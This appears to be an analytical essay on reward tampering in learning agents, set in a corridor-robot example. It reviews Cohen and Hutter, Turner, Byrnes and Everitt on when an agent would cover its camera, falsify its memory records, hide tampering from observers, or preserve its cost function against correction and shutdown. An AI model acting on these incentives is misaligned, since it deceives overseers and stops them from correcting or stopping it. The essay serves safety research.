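In ordinary experience the box and the camera agree, so both models predict the data equally well and the last ratio is 1. The odds therefore stay at their initial value, however much of this experience the agent collects.

The agent can make the two models' predictions differ by holding a piece of paper with a 0 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.7. The distal model then predicts a cost of 0.7, the proximal model predicts 0, and the agent receives 0. No experiment can favor the distal model, because the cost reaches the agent through the camera. The paper's abstract states the general point that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

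Whether the test is worth making depends on how long the agent expects to benefit. Suppose the test costs k, the agent gives the proximal model a probability p, and control of the reading would save g at each of the T steps that remain. The test is worthwhile if

p × g × T > k

If p is 0.01, g is 0.5 and k is 2, the agent should test when it has more than 400 steps left. If p were one in a billion, with g and k unchanged, it would need more than four billion steps.

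The full argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its cost at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't consider the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one from the start.
4. Testing the two models costs little.
5. Some available course of action would give the agent lasting control of the reading, even against people's wishes.
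6. An agent much more capable than its opponents will probably beat them if winning is possible.

The first four lead to the test with the paper. The last two lead to a conclusion about human survival. People would switch off a machine they caught holding paper in front of its camera, so the agent has to stop them if it is to keep the reading low for good, and it can always use more resources to make interruption a little less likely. Cohen and Hutter wrote in an article for The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

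Cohen names agents for which some of the assumptions fail. Assumption 3 fails for a chess program, which can explain its results with the rule "I score when I win". That rule is far simpler than a theory about a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records the score. Assumption 4 fails for an agent that cares only about the next few steps, because a test would take up too much of that time. Cohen has also designed a pessimistic agent that violates assumption 2. It judges each action by whichever of its plausible models predicts the worst outcome, so it avoids experiments whose results it can't foresee.

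Engineers might try to make the proximal model less plausible by holding up the paper themselves and pressing a button that means "ignore this reading". But the agent could then adopt the model "my cost is what the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button", which fits the new data just as well. This model is slightly more complicated. Cohen would like researchers to find out whether repeating such steps could make the proximal model so complicated that the agent ignores it.

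The most disputable claims are Assumption 3 and a premise beneath all six assumptions, that the agent treats the incoming cost as the thing to minimise. A doctor who dips a thermometer in hot tea learns that thermometers can mislead. She already had an aim before the test, so she doesn't conclude that it was always to produce low thermometer readings. The test with the paper makes an agent pursue the reading only if the agent was relying on the signal to learn what its goal is.

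### Turner's objection

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training need not produce an agent of that kind. The essay mainly concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network that chooses actions directly. Let π(a | x) be the probability that the network takes action a after seeing image x, and let W be its weights. In a simple version, after the action has led to a total cost C, the training algorithm makes the update

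W′ = W − η (C − C̄) ∇ log π(a | x)

where C̄ is the average cost, η is a small step size, and the gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes a more likely. An action that led to a below-average cost becomes more likely in similar situations. The cost affects the size and direction of the change, but it isn't an input to the network, and the network doesn't have to represent it.

Turner therefore suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that the button drives its training. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has never strengthened any tendency to seek button presses. A robot that wants rubbish in bins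 might even avoid the button, since it can foresee that pressing it would train it to care about buttons and leave the rubbish where it is.

Training selects for low recorded cost, but Turner argues that this need not eventually produce agents that pursue low recorded cost, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. Cohen starts from the same ambiguity, but Turner draws the opposite lesson, that data that fit both hypotheses can't favour an agent that cares about the reading over one that cares about the world.

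Some theorems show that certain learning algorithms converge on the policy with the lowest possible cost, which would include tampering wherever tampering minimizes cost. These theorems typically require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. Turner points out that a real robot that did this would soon destroy itself, so the theorems don't show that a real robot will discover tampering.

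### Replies to Turner

Cohen's main reply concerns agents that must work out new tasks as they go. In the Hear This Idea interview, he imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must learn early in each game what counts as success, and it can learn this only from something it observes, such as the score. It must therefore treat some observation as evidence about its goal, and it may be able to interfere with that observation.

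This is a good reply for an agent that keeps receiving the signal and learning from it. It is weaker for a cleaning robot whose training ended at the factory, since the robot already has its habits and may no longer receive any cost. *Two Notions of a Goal* (2025), a forum post that applies a similar distinction to Turner's claim, notes that once training stops, an agent acts on what it has learned without learning from further feedback, while an agent that never stops learning does both together.

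Cohen also considers an agent that would maximise reward far better than any person, and asks, "is that really going to happen without trying?" Turner could accept that scoring so well on the training tasks takes trying, but a robot might earn a superb score by trying to collect rubbish. The two views differ only where collecting rubbish conflicts with lowering the reading.

Some of the disagreement is about words. Cohen thinks that saying a program simply wants to win at chess, as Turner would, is equivalent to saying that it believes reward comes from winning at chess. He prefers the second description because it shows how strongly the program must be biased towards the distal model. On this reading, Turner is predicting that assumption 3 will often fail. Cohen expects such closed-mindedness to make an agent less capable. If a star has always been on the right-hand side of the screen and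 then appears on the left, a good agent should try one interpretation, see what it scores, and switch if necessary.

Turner's best-known example is evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants without making most of them care about it. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and can test a disposition only by letting people live with it. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them, but a learning algorithm with a world model could simulate a world with sperm banks and train on the simulation. In the same way, a robot could learn the benefits of covering its lens from simulated experience, without ever having covered it. This is a serious problem for the claim that training has not strengthened a tendency to tamper if the agent never tampered during training, because the agent must also never have tampered in the experience its world model simulated.

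Turner revised part of his argument in 2025, writing that he hadn't appreciated in 2022 that language models already know about rewards when reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about getting reward can therefore occur early, and training can strengthen them. He now thinks it more likely that an AI will pursue reward for its own sake, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce this spontaneously.

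### A planner, a policy and a critic

Much of this disagreement disappears once one specifies how the agent chooses its actions. In his essay, Turner accepts that AIXI, the idealised agent on which Ring and Orseau modelled theirs, would seize control of its reward, because it searches explicitly for the actions with the highest reward. He suggests in a footnote that the key factor is probably how much of an agent's computation consists of search when it is deciding what to do.

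| What chooses the action | How it treats a tampering plan it has never tried | What changes if tampering then lowers the recorded cost |
|---|---|---|
| A planner that computes the hard-wired cost of predicted states | Chooses it if the forecast total is lowest | Its forecasts improve |
| A policy trained by reward | Makes no comparison of plans, and acts as training has shaped it | Tampering becomes more likely |
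| A planner guided mainly by a critic | Relies on the critic's estimate, learned from other situations | The critic's estimate falls |

The explicit planner in LeCun's proposal satisfies the disputed premise by construction. Engineers have connected its intrinsic cost to the encoded state, so it doesn't have to guess where the cost comes from. If that state depends only on the current image, the planner is like an agent already certain of the proximal model. It doesn't need the test with the paper, only a correct forecast. Everitt and colleagues likewise analyse agents that optimise their reward by design, so Turner's objection doesn't affect their results.

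A policy trained by reward fits Turner's account better, but the protection depends on its never having tampered by accident. Suppose a robot in training has a 1 in 10,000 chance of blocking its lens in each corridor. It has about a 10% chance of doing so at least once over 1,000 corridors, and is almost certain to over 100,000. Each time it blocks the lens and the recorded cost comes out below average, the update makes blocking more likely. For such cases, Turner advises keeping the button out of the AI's reach until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do to the AI itself.

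LeCun's fast mode computes no cost, but it imitates the planner, so it would probably learn to cover the lens in narrow corridors if the planner did.

### How a critic judges something new

In LeCun's design, the critic accounts for costs beyond the planner's horizon. Byrnes argues in *Reward Function Design* (2025) that agents with critics generally judge their complicated plans by the critic, not by the true reward function. Training makes the critic approximate the reward function in familiar situations, but an inventive plan leads to unfamiliar ones, where the two can differ.

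His example is an addictive drug. A person's reward system would respond strongly to the drug, but many people who have never taken it avoid it because they don't want to become addicted. The brain has learned to estimate that taking the drug would be bad, and that estimate decides what the person does. Some people go further and change their reward system to match the estimate. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the opioids' effect.

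For example, in the earlier corridor case, covering the lens has a recorded cost of 1 + 2 = 3, against 4 for the detour. Suppose the robot looks only one step ahead and uses its critic to estimate the cost after that. The critic has never received data from a covered lens in a corridor, but it has learned from dark cupboards, where the robot kept getting stuck, that darkness leads to a further cost of about 6. The robot therefore estimates the cost of covering its lens at 1 + 6 = 7 and takes the detour.

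Now suppose that coats brush over the lens while the robot is passing people. Each time, the further recorded cost is only 2, and the critic closes half the gap between its estimate and that figure:

| Accidents so far | Critic's estimate for darkness | Estimated cost of covering the lens | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 7 | Detour |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | Detour |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | Either |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | Cover the lens |

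After its lens is covered by accident three times, the robot starts covering the lens itself. Byrnes regards tampering with one's own reward as a similar attractor, like an addiction. An agent can understand how tampering works without finding it appealing, but experiencing it changes the estimates the agent uses to judge it next time.

The robot's first aversion came from a lucky error in its critic. If the robot had never been in a dark cupboard, the critic might have estimated the cost of darkness as zero, and the robot would have covered the lens at the first opportunity. A critic can therefore make an agent either less or more inclined to tamper than its recorded cost would justify. Byrnes made this point about LeCun's design in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. If the critic gives some strange plan an unusually low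 cost, a capable agent's search will tend to find that plan.

In LeCun's version the critic has less influence than in this example, because the planner also adds up the hard-wired cost of every state within its horizon. Covering the lens lowers that cost within seconds, so the planner's total would include most of the benefit, and only a strongly unfavourable estimate from the critic could outweigh it. Whether the planner chose a scheme that takes weeks to lower the cost would depend almost entirely on the critic.

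### Byrnes on designing the reward function

Learning tends to erode a critic's aversion to tampering. *Reward Function Design* describes a choice between two dangers. If training continues until an agent's desires closely fit the reward function, the agent will exploit the function's errors. If training stops early, the agent's desires depend on chance events in its history, and nobody knows how they will extend to new situations. Byrnes thinks switching off learning after a fixed time is too crude, but he has no full solution.

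Punishing the agent for tampering has a related problem. Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. Under such a function, a penalty for lying is no different from a penalty for getting caught lying, and he expects the agent to learn to avoid getting caught. By the same reasoning, a robot that is penalized whenever someone finds its lens covered may learn to uncover it before anyone looks.

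Another of Byrnes's examples concerns the difference between a reading and the world. Evolution could build a brain circuit that detects a large spider in view, but not one that directly detects a spider the animal knows is nearby but can't see. If only the first triggered a bad feeling, the animal would gradually learn that closing its eyes stops the feeling. Yet people who close their eyes still feel uneasy about the spider. Byrnes explains this by proposing that learned predictors in the brain also feed into the reward system, so that believing a spider is near is itself unpleasant.

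If Byrnes's hypothesis about the brain is right, brains already compute part of their cost from beliefs, similar to what Hibbard proposed. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes writes that his theory of human social instincts still needs much more work, especially experiments. Computing cost from beliefs would also fit poorly with LeCun's design, in which the intrinsic cost must never learn. A learned predictor feeding the intrinsic cost would let an unseen person in the corridor raise the robot's cost, but designers would then have to protect the predictor from drift and manipulation.

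Despite this, Byrnes is not optimistic. His 2026 posts include *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* and *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI*. He thinks the argument that training will produce ruthless agents is very strong for future systems but less applicable to today's language models, which in his view still owe most of their abilities to imitating people.

### Observations that would favour each side

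Turner's essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In late 2025 he specified that, after ordinary training, the agent should choose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and should try to influence the reward signal itself. An agent that finds an unintended way to satisfy the task description wouldn't count. The language models that Africa and Ting trained on their own grades wouldn't settle the question either, because inflating the grades lowered their recorded cost during training.

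If Cohen's argument is right, an agent that has never tampered should run tests that take little effort and make the reading differ from the world, such as briefly holding an object in front of its camera while it monitors its cost. It should then change its behaviour based on the result. If capable agents with long horizons understood how their sensors worked and had safe opportunities to run such tests, but still kept to the task, that would support Turner's view.

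For an agent guided by a critic, researchers could check the critic's estimate for a covered lens before the agent has experienced one. They could then train two copies of the agent, one of which has its lens accidentally covered a few times. Byrnes's account predicts that the two may behave differently even though both understand cameras equally well. If both covered their lenses as soon as they understood the benefit, the critic would matter less than Byrnes thinks.

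Engineers can compute the forecast cost of each plan an explicit planner considers, so they don't need to test its motives. If the planner found the covered-lens plan and forecast the lowest total cost for it, but still took the detour, then something other than the stated cost must determine its actions.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret in an agent that plans far ahead. Cohen expects such an agent, if it cares about the reading, to avoid small, visible acts of tampering, because people would respond by shutting it down. An agent that cares about the world would avoid them too. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to give the agent a chance to tamper when it believes nobody will notice or interfere.

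## How an agent's behaviour biases the critic it learns from

A critic learns from the agent's records, and the agent's behaviour affects what those records contain. A robot that always avoids a storeroom collects no data on the cost of crossing it, and a robot whose camera is covered whenever it meets people records those meetings as low-cost. So the critic can be badly wrong even if its training works as designed and the agent has no plan to influence it.

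### How the critic learns from memory

In the 2022 design, the intrinsic cost module writes triplets to memory, each consisting of a time τ (tau), the state s[τ] and the intrinsic cost of that state. To train the critic, the system retrieves an earlier state together with the cost recorded δ steps later, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error

(IC(s[τ+δ]) − TC(s[τ]))²

LeCun presents this as the simplest scheme and compares it to A2C, an established reinforcement learning method. More complex schemes could predict a discounted sum of later costs or a distribution of them.

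Suppose the memory holds n records that start from the same state, with later costs y₁ to yₙ. If the critic outputs v for that state, its total squared error is (y₁ − v)² + … + (yₙ − v)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

v = (y₁ + … + yₙ) / n

For a given state, the best-fitting critic predicts the average of the recorded costs. That average is a good estimate if the agent has visited the state often enough, the recorded costs are right, and the records describe things that happened. The last condition can fail because the memory in LeCun's architecture stores states that the world model predicted during planning as well as states that the agent perceived.

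### The hot stove effect

Suppose a robot's usual route costs 4, and a shortcut through a storeroom costs 2 on average. The first time the robot takes the shortcut, a box falls on it, and it records a cost of 10. The critic now predicts 10 for the shortcut, so the robot keeps to its usual route and never collects the data that would show the 10 was bad luck.

The opposite mistake, underestimating a cost, doesn't last. If the storeroom really costs 10 but the robot happens to record a 2 on its first trip, it will go back. The second trip costs 10, the average rises to 6, and the robot returns to its usual route.

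Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains even if the learner samples a bad-looking option less often instead of avoiding it entirely. In his example, restated in terms of costs, an option's costs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner samples it twice, then takes ten more samples if the average cost looks low but only one more if it looks high.

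The learner's final estimate is 0.141 too high on average and too high in 58.7% of cases. If the first two samples average 1 too high, one more sample reduces the expected error only to 2/3, but if they average 1 too low, ten more reduce it to 1/6. The learner makes no mistake in processing its data, which it only averages. Even an ideal Bayesian learner, whose estimates are right on average across many options, will overestimate the cost more often than not when the quantities are normally distributed. More samples reduce the bias, but a robot that avoids the storeroom completely collects no more.

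People may show the same pattern. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) gave participants two identical options and arranged the early outcomes so that one looked better. When the good outcome was the absence of an expected unpleasant event, participants' behaviour showed signs of a lasting bias.

The hot stove effect can also help the designers, as when getting stuck in dark cupboards made a robot reluctant to cover its lens.

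### When a planner gathers the data

When a critic rates a state too favourably, the error is corrected only if the agent visits that state. In some current systems, the critic evaluates one way of acting while the agent follows another. TD-MPC2, a model-based learning method, chooses actions with a planner, but its critic estimates how well a simpler policy network would do. The planner usually outperforms the network, so the training data contain little of what the network would have done. The critic's errors about the network's behaviour therefore go uncorrected, and the planner uses the same critic to evaluate the end of each plan.

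Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, measured the result in simulation by comparing the critic's estimates with the average return over 100 episodes. The critic overestimated the return, which is the same as underestimating the cost:

| Task | Numbers needed to specify an action | Overestimate of return |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid sliding | 61 | 746% |
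| Humanoid running | 61 | 2,159% |

A small example in the paper shows how the error can persist. An agent that looks one step ahead always starts on the left of a simple map, where it sees a reward of 10 and takes it. It therefore never visits a different end point, whose value its critic overestimates. When it later starts on the right, it follows the critic to that end point. An agent that followed only its critic would have gone there at once and found the mistake.

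The direction of the error can vary. *Dream-MPC* repeated the measurement on a dog-running task and found a smaller overestimate early in training that became an underestimate by the end. The paper also trained TD-MPC2 without its planner. The resulting critic greatly underestimated the returns of a much better policy and gave nearly the same estimate for every episode, apparently because its training data included no good running. Training with the planner made these errors much smaller because the planner explored more widely.

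LeCun's critic averages the costs that followed whatever the agent did, so it has no separate policy to evaluate and this particular mismatch need not arise. But the planner also uses the critic to judge many plans that it doesn't carry out. If an error isn't large enough to make the planner choose a plan, the agent won't get the experience that would correct it, and the same error could change which plan it chooses in another situation.

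An agent's behaviour can also leave a combination of features out of the data. To demonstrate this, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a language model to give good answers containing the word "AI" and poor answers without it. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers on helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers had otherwise similar content, it ranked the one without "AI" higher 79.4% of the time. But a reward model trained on these rankings scored the answer with "AI" higher in 76.9% of such pairs. Further training of the language model against that reward model raised the share of its answers containing the word from 19.4% to 100%.

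A reward model learns from the system's own output in much the same way as a critic, although it scores answers directly and is not a critic in LeCun's sense. In one case, the rankings were honest, but the data contained too few good answers without a particular word for training to separate quality from use of that word. When the researchers made answers with and without the word equally good, the word did not spread.

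### Records made with the camera covered

If a robot's camera is covered while the robot passes a person, the robot records a low cost. If the critic already underestimates the cost of passing people, training on this record reinforces the error instead of correcting it.

Suppose passing a person really costs 20. The robot sees the person from a distance, so the earlier state in each record is "person ahead". In a fraction f of the records, something covers the camera before the robot reaches the person, and the later cost shows 0. It doesn't matter here whether the robot covered the camera itself or a coat brushed against it. The critic's average squared error is

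(1 − f)(20 − v)² + f(0 − v)²

and its derivative is 2v − 40(1 − f), which is zero when

v = 20(1 − f)

The robot compares this prediction with the detour's cost of 4. It prefers to pass the person once 20(1 − f) is less than 4, that is, once f exceeds 0.8.

| Fraction f of records with the camera covered | Critic's prediction for "person ahead" | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | Detour |
| 0.5 | 10 | Detour |
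| 0.8 | 4 | Either |
| 0.9 | 2 | Pass the person |

Uncovering the camera doesn't correct the critic, because the old records are still in the average. At f = 0.9, the robot can see the person clearly and still predict a further cost of 2.

In LeCun's design, the critic's bias affects only decisions made from far away, because the planner counts the full hard-wired cost of 20 for any person within its horizon. For example, the robot may choose a corridor while the person is beyond that horizon. Once the robot gets closer, the planner will favour turning back, but by then the corridor may be too narrow to turn around in.

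Records made with a clear camera correct the critic only until the robot switches to the detour. Suppose the critic has 100 records, 90 of them made with the camera covered. After 13 passes with a clear camera, the covered share falls to 90/113, the predicted cost of passing rises to 4.07, and the robot switches. By then it has passed 13 people at a real cost of 20 each. The correction stops there, because a robot that takes the detour makes no more records of passing. The critic's prediction is still almost 16 too low, and if a blocked door raises the cost of the detour to 5, the robot will start passing people again.

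LeCun mentions that the stored states may include information about the agent's actions. If they show that the robot is about to cover its lens, the critic can learn separate averages, 20 for passing with a clear camera and 0 for passing with a covered one. The robot would then choose correctly when it intended to keep its camera clear. But the 0 accurately predicts the recorded cost, so the robot still has its original incentive to cover the lens. This also doesn't help with coats, which the robot can't foresee.

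Errors of this kind can also reinforce themselves. *Asymptotic Theory for IV-Based Reinforcement Learning with Potential Endogeneity* (2021) describes a manager who sets riders' incentives using performance figures that the riders can manipulate. The figures make incentives look more effective than they are, so the manager raises them, and this biased decision affects the next round of data. The paper calls the additional error "reinforcement bias". Similarly, a robot whose critic underestimates the cost of passing people will pass more of them, and if its camera is usually covered when it does, most of the new records will also show 0.

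A working system has already learned from records that were corrupted by accident. *The Fly That Stopped* (2026) describes an autonomous agent that tests computer systems for security flaws. Recording errors in its software produced false rewards, and the agent had trained on them before the researchers found out, so they had to rerun that campaign's entire comparison of learning methods. The paper says that contaminated behaviour "has no offline fix", presumably because correcting the numbers afterwards does not supply the data a correctly trained agent would have collected. The agent's rate limiter, a safety feature, caused a different error. Under heavy load, it returned artificial error messages that looked just like failures of the system under test, so a learner would come to avoid the systems the limiter was protecting.

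### Records of events that never happened

Imagined records can bias a critic in the same way. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts that people always step aside, so every imagined pass is recorded with a cost of 0. If a fraction g of the critic's records are imagined and the rest correctly record a cost of 20, the critic predicts 20(1 − g). Imagining a pass takes only computing time, so g can easily be large. With 100 real passes and 900 imagined ones, the prediction is 2. LeCun's triplets have no entry that marks a state as imagined, so the critic's training gives both kinds of record the same weight.

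The planner's search probably makes this worse, because it favours plans whose costs the world model underestimates. If the world model has learned that a covered lens shows an empty corridor, imagined plans can also fill the memory with covered-lens records before the robot ever covers its lens on purpose.

Training a critic partly on imagined data is normal practice. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) follows DreamerV3, a widely used method, in training its critic on both imagined and recorded sequences. *DexWAC* (2026), a system for controlling robot hands, trains its critic first on recorded movements and then on imagined ones. When the robot is working, the critic picks the best of 32 proposed movements without using the world model, so any error the critic learned from the world model directly affects the choice.

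Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, tested how much an agent depends on visiting states where its world model's predictions are wrong. They ran DreamerV3 on 31 simulated tasks. An "active" agent collected its own data, and a "passive" agent learned from the active agent's complete records. A "tandem" agent received the same batches of data in the same order as the active agent, and differed only in its random starting weights.

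The agents that collected no data did worse on many tasks. In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. Half the points on its final route lay in cells with at least 650 recorded visits, compared with 54.5 for the passive agent and 37 for the tandem agent. Chen and colleagues explain that every agent learns to exploit errors in its world model, but the active agent then visits the places where its model predicted high rewards, and the new data correct the model. A passive agent learns from data shaped by another agent's errors, which may not correct its own.

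Giving the other agents the active agent's world model did not always close the gap, so errors in what they had learned about acting must also have contributed. The study measured scores and world-model errors rather than the critic's errors, so its evidence about critics is indirect. But it does show that even perfectly accurate data can fail to correct an agent that didn't collect them.

### What would correct the critic

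Exploration is the natural remedy for the hot stove effect. *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (2026) cites a standard result that, for a fixed policy, estimates converge to the true values if the agent keeps updating every state-action pair forever. In practice, agents need much less exploration than that. When Chen and colleagues let passive agents collect 10% of their data themselves, the agents largely caught up with the active ones. Collecting data only when the world model's errors were unusually high reduced the share they had to collect to 5.67% on average. Data from an agent rewarded for exploring also helped, but on two difficult tasks pure exploration produced too little relevant experience, and a mixture of exploration and task rewards worked better.

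A critic that tends to be optimistic also encourages exploration. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) found that agents with small policy networks had critics that underestimated returns, and suggested that this led them to explore less and gather poorer data. But exploring in a real corridor would mean passing real people, so a corridor robot's designers would want it to do most of its exploring in simulation. Exploration also corrects the critic only if the robot records what happens correctly. If its camera is covered on most exploratory trips, those trips add more recorded costs of 0, and the critic converges on 0 rather than the intended cost of 20.

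Importance weighting corrects for how often the agent took each action. It weights each record by its probability under the behaviour that engineers want to evaluate, divided by its probability under the behaviour that produced the data. If the robot covered its lens on 90% of passes and the engineers want to know the cost of never doing so, covered records get a weight of 0 and clear ones a weight of 10. The critic then correctly predicts 20. With 100 records, however, only ten contribute to that prediction, and if the robot covered its lens every time, no weights can recover the true cost. The method also needs a log of when the robot covered its lens, and no such log exists when a coat covers it.

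Other weighting methods try to find corrupted data without a log. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) tests one on datasets in which a fraction of the trajectories have reversed rewards, noisy states, shuffled outcomes or disturbed actions. A fixed random seed determines the corruption in these datasets. Success on them would not show that the method can deal with tampering, because the corruption in the corridor depends on what the robot does.

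A pessimistic critic assigns high costs to uncertain states. One version trains several critics and adds a penalty where they disagree. Disagreement is a useful warning of error. In *Dream-MPC*'s tests on the running dog, the rank correlation between disagreement and the size of the critic's error was between 0.46 and 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. This penalty would discourage a robot from covering its lens for the first time, but it would do little at f = 0.9, because critics trained on the same plentiful records would all predict about 2.

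A penalty based on the spread of the recorded costs would do better. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) argues that a variance-based correction is enough to control overestimated returns. In the corridor, a mixture of zeros and twenties has a standard deviation of 20√(f(1 − f)), which is 6 when f is 0.9. Adding one standard deviation raises the critic's prediction from 2 to 8, and the robot takes the detour. It now starts passing people when the fraction of covered records reaches about 0.97, instead of 0.8. If every record shows 0, the standard deviation is also 0 and the penalty has no effect.

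Pessimism strengthens the hot stove effect, because a penalty on rarely visited states keeps them rarely visited. It can also make the better action look worse than it is. In an example from *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the correction leaves no error in the value of the worse of two actions but undervalues the better one by 0.4. The agent then picks the worse action whenever the true difference is less than 0.4. *Dream-MPC* reports that adding a disagreement penalty to TD-MPC2's planner lowered its average score on a set of humanoid tasks from 761 to 166, though nearly all of that fall came from a single reaching task.

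Auditing the records is the most direct way to deal with corrupted costs. The security agent's designers retested 101 of its 350 findings on the live systems and confirmed them all, though they had mostly chosen findings with stronger evidence. Engineers could compare a corridor robot's records with footage from a ceiling camera, delete the records made while its lens was covered, and retrain the critic. LeCun's design allows this retraining because only the intrinsic cost has to stay fixed.

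How thorough the audit must be depends on its purpose. With 90 covered records and 10 clear ones, deleting 51 of the covered records is enough to make the robot prefer a detour that costs 4. To bring the critic's prediction within 2 of the true cost, the engineers would have to find and delete at least 89 of the 90. They should also label or discard imagined records, since those passes never took place and there is no ceiling-camera footage to check them against.

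## When an agent would plan to influence its critic

A robot can bias its critic by accident, for example by avoiding a storeroom or letting coats brush over its lens. It would do so on purpose only if a biased critic served its objective, and that depends on which critic it uses to evaluate future outcomes.

Suppose the corridor robot can write false records into its memory today at a cost of 1. By next week, these records would lower the critic's estimate for "person ahead" from 20 to 2. The robot will meet one person next week, and a detour will cost 4.

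| How the robot judges next week | Leave the critic alone | Bias the critic | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By next week's critic | 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Bias it |
| By today's critic, knowing that next week's critic will choose the route | 4 | 1 + 20 = 21 | Leave it alone |
| By today's critic, as if today's critic will also choose the route | 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 | Leave it alone |

The robot in the top row treats the critic's output as the cost itself. In LeCun's design that would be a mistake, because the critic only forecasts the hard-wired cost, and a robot that drives past the person with a clear camera will still record the 20. Meta AI's preview describes the agent's ultimate goal as minimising the intrinsic cost over the long run, and a falsely low forecast doesn't help with that. The mistake is more natural in an agent that learns its whole cost function from feedback and has no hard-wired cost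 to check it against.

The robot in the middle row has a reason to protect its critic. It would accept an added cost of up to 16 to stop anyone, including an engineer, from making the same change. The robot in the bottom row would accept no added cost to make the change or to prevent it.

### Current-cost planning

The two robots that leave the critic alone both use current-cost planning, which means they judge every imagined future by the cost function they have now. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who they think may have been the first to encounter the problem, in work they date to 2007. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, had already described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. Before making a change, the program must prove that making it now would give higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. The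 utility formula is among the axioms the program starts with. To adopt a rewrite that declared every outcome perfect, the program would have to prove that the rewrite was better under the old formula. It would usually fail, because the rewritten program would have no reason to achieve anything.

This safeguard means that the machine must skip any improvement it can't prove useful, a limitation Schmidhuber accepts. The safeguard also protects only the formula. A typical utility in the paper adds up rewards that reach the machine as inputs, so the machine could still have a reason to tamper with those inputs.

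Let φ[t] be the settings of the cost function at time t. An agent that judges each moment by the function it will have at that moment minimises

the sum, over future times t, of C(S[t]; φ[t])

A current-cost planner that decides at time k minimises

the sum, over future times t, of C(S[t]; φ[k])

The agent can't gain by changing φ[k], because those settings are already fixed when it decides.

However, the agent may undo its own work when its cost function changes. It might push rocks into a goal area, then take them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency (TI), and they distinguish two kinds of current-cost planner. A "TI-considering" agent foresees that its later choices will follow a different cost function, while a "TI-ignoring" agent plans as though its present function will choose all its later actions. Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that agents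 will want to preserve their goals applies only to agents that foresee the change.

### Rocks and diamonds with a modifiable cost

The difference matters in the gridworld where the agent can flip how rocks and diamonds count. With the sign reversed, its recorded cost at each step is

−(φ_d × diamonds in the goal area + φ_r × rocks in the goal area)

Each setting is +1 or −1. At first φ_r is +1 and φ_d is −1, and the user's correction swaps them. Suppose the agent can push one diamond and two rocks into the goal area. The table includes two designs that learn their cost function in a protected way, explained below.

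| Design | What it does | Cost per step, by the function it uses | Intended cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges by future cost functions | Sets both values to +1 and collects everything | −3 | +1 |
| Current-cost planner that foresees changes | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks | −2 | +2 |
| Current-cost planner that ignores changes | Passes the user and collects the diamond | −1 | −1 |
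| Direct learner | Goes to the user at once, then collects the diamond | −1 | −1 |
| Counterfactual learner | Predicts the user's correction and collects the diamond | −1 | −1 |

With these numbers, the agent that protects its cost function does worse than the one that tampers with it, because the function it protects is wrong. The planner that ignores changes succeeds partly because the user stands directly in its way and it has no reason to walk around them. It also has no reason to seek the user out, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would probably collect rocks.

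Everitt and colleagues state their general results under three assumptions:

- **Private:** the cost function affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- **Uninformative:** the function's settings reveal nothing about how the world will respond to an action.
- **State-based:** a cost function scores each moment by the state of the world at that moment, whatever cost function the agent has by then.

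Their first five claims, in terms of costs, are:

1. An agent that minimises its recorded cost may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its cost function. One exception is a function that already gives every state the lowest possible cost.
2. Under all three assumptions, a current-cost planner that foresees changes can have only one instrumental goal for its cost function, which is to preserve it.
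3. If the function is private and state-based, a current-cost planner that ignores changes has no instrumental goal to influence it.
4. A direct learner treats the intended cost function as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Under matching assumptions about the feedback, its only possible instrumental goal for the feedback is to make it more informative about the intended function.
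5. A counterfactual learner uses the cost function it would have had if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. Under all three assumptions, its only possible instrumental goal for its actual function is to make it more informative about that hypothetical one.

The assumptions can fail in ordinary situations. An agent's cost function isn't private if other people can inspect it, and the agent may then change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. An agent that foresees changes may also make one just to see the user's reaction, if that reaction would reveal something useful.

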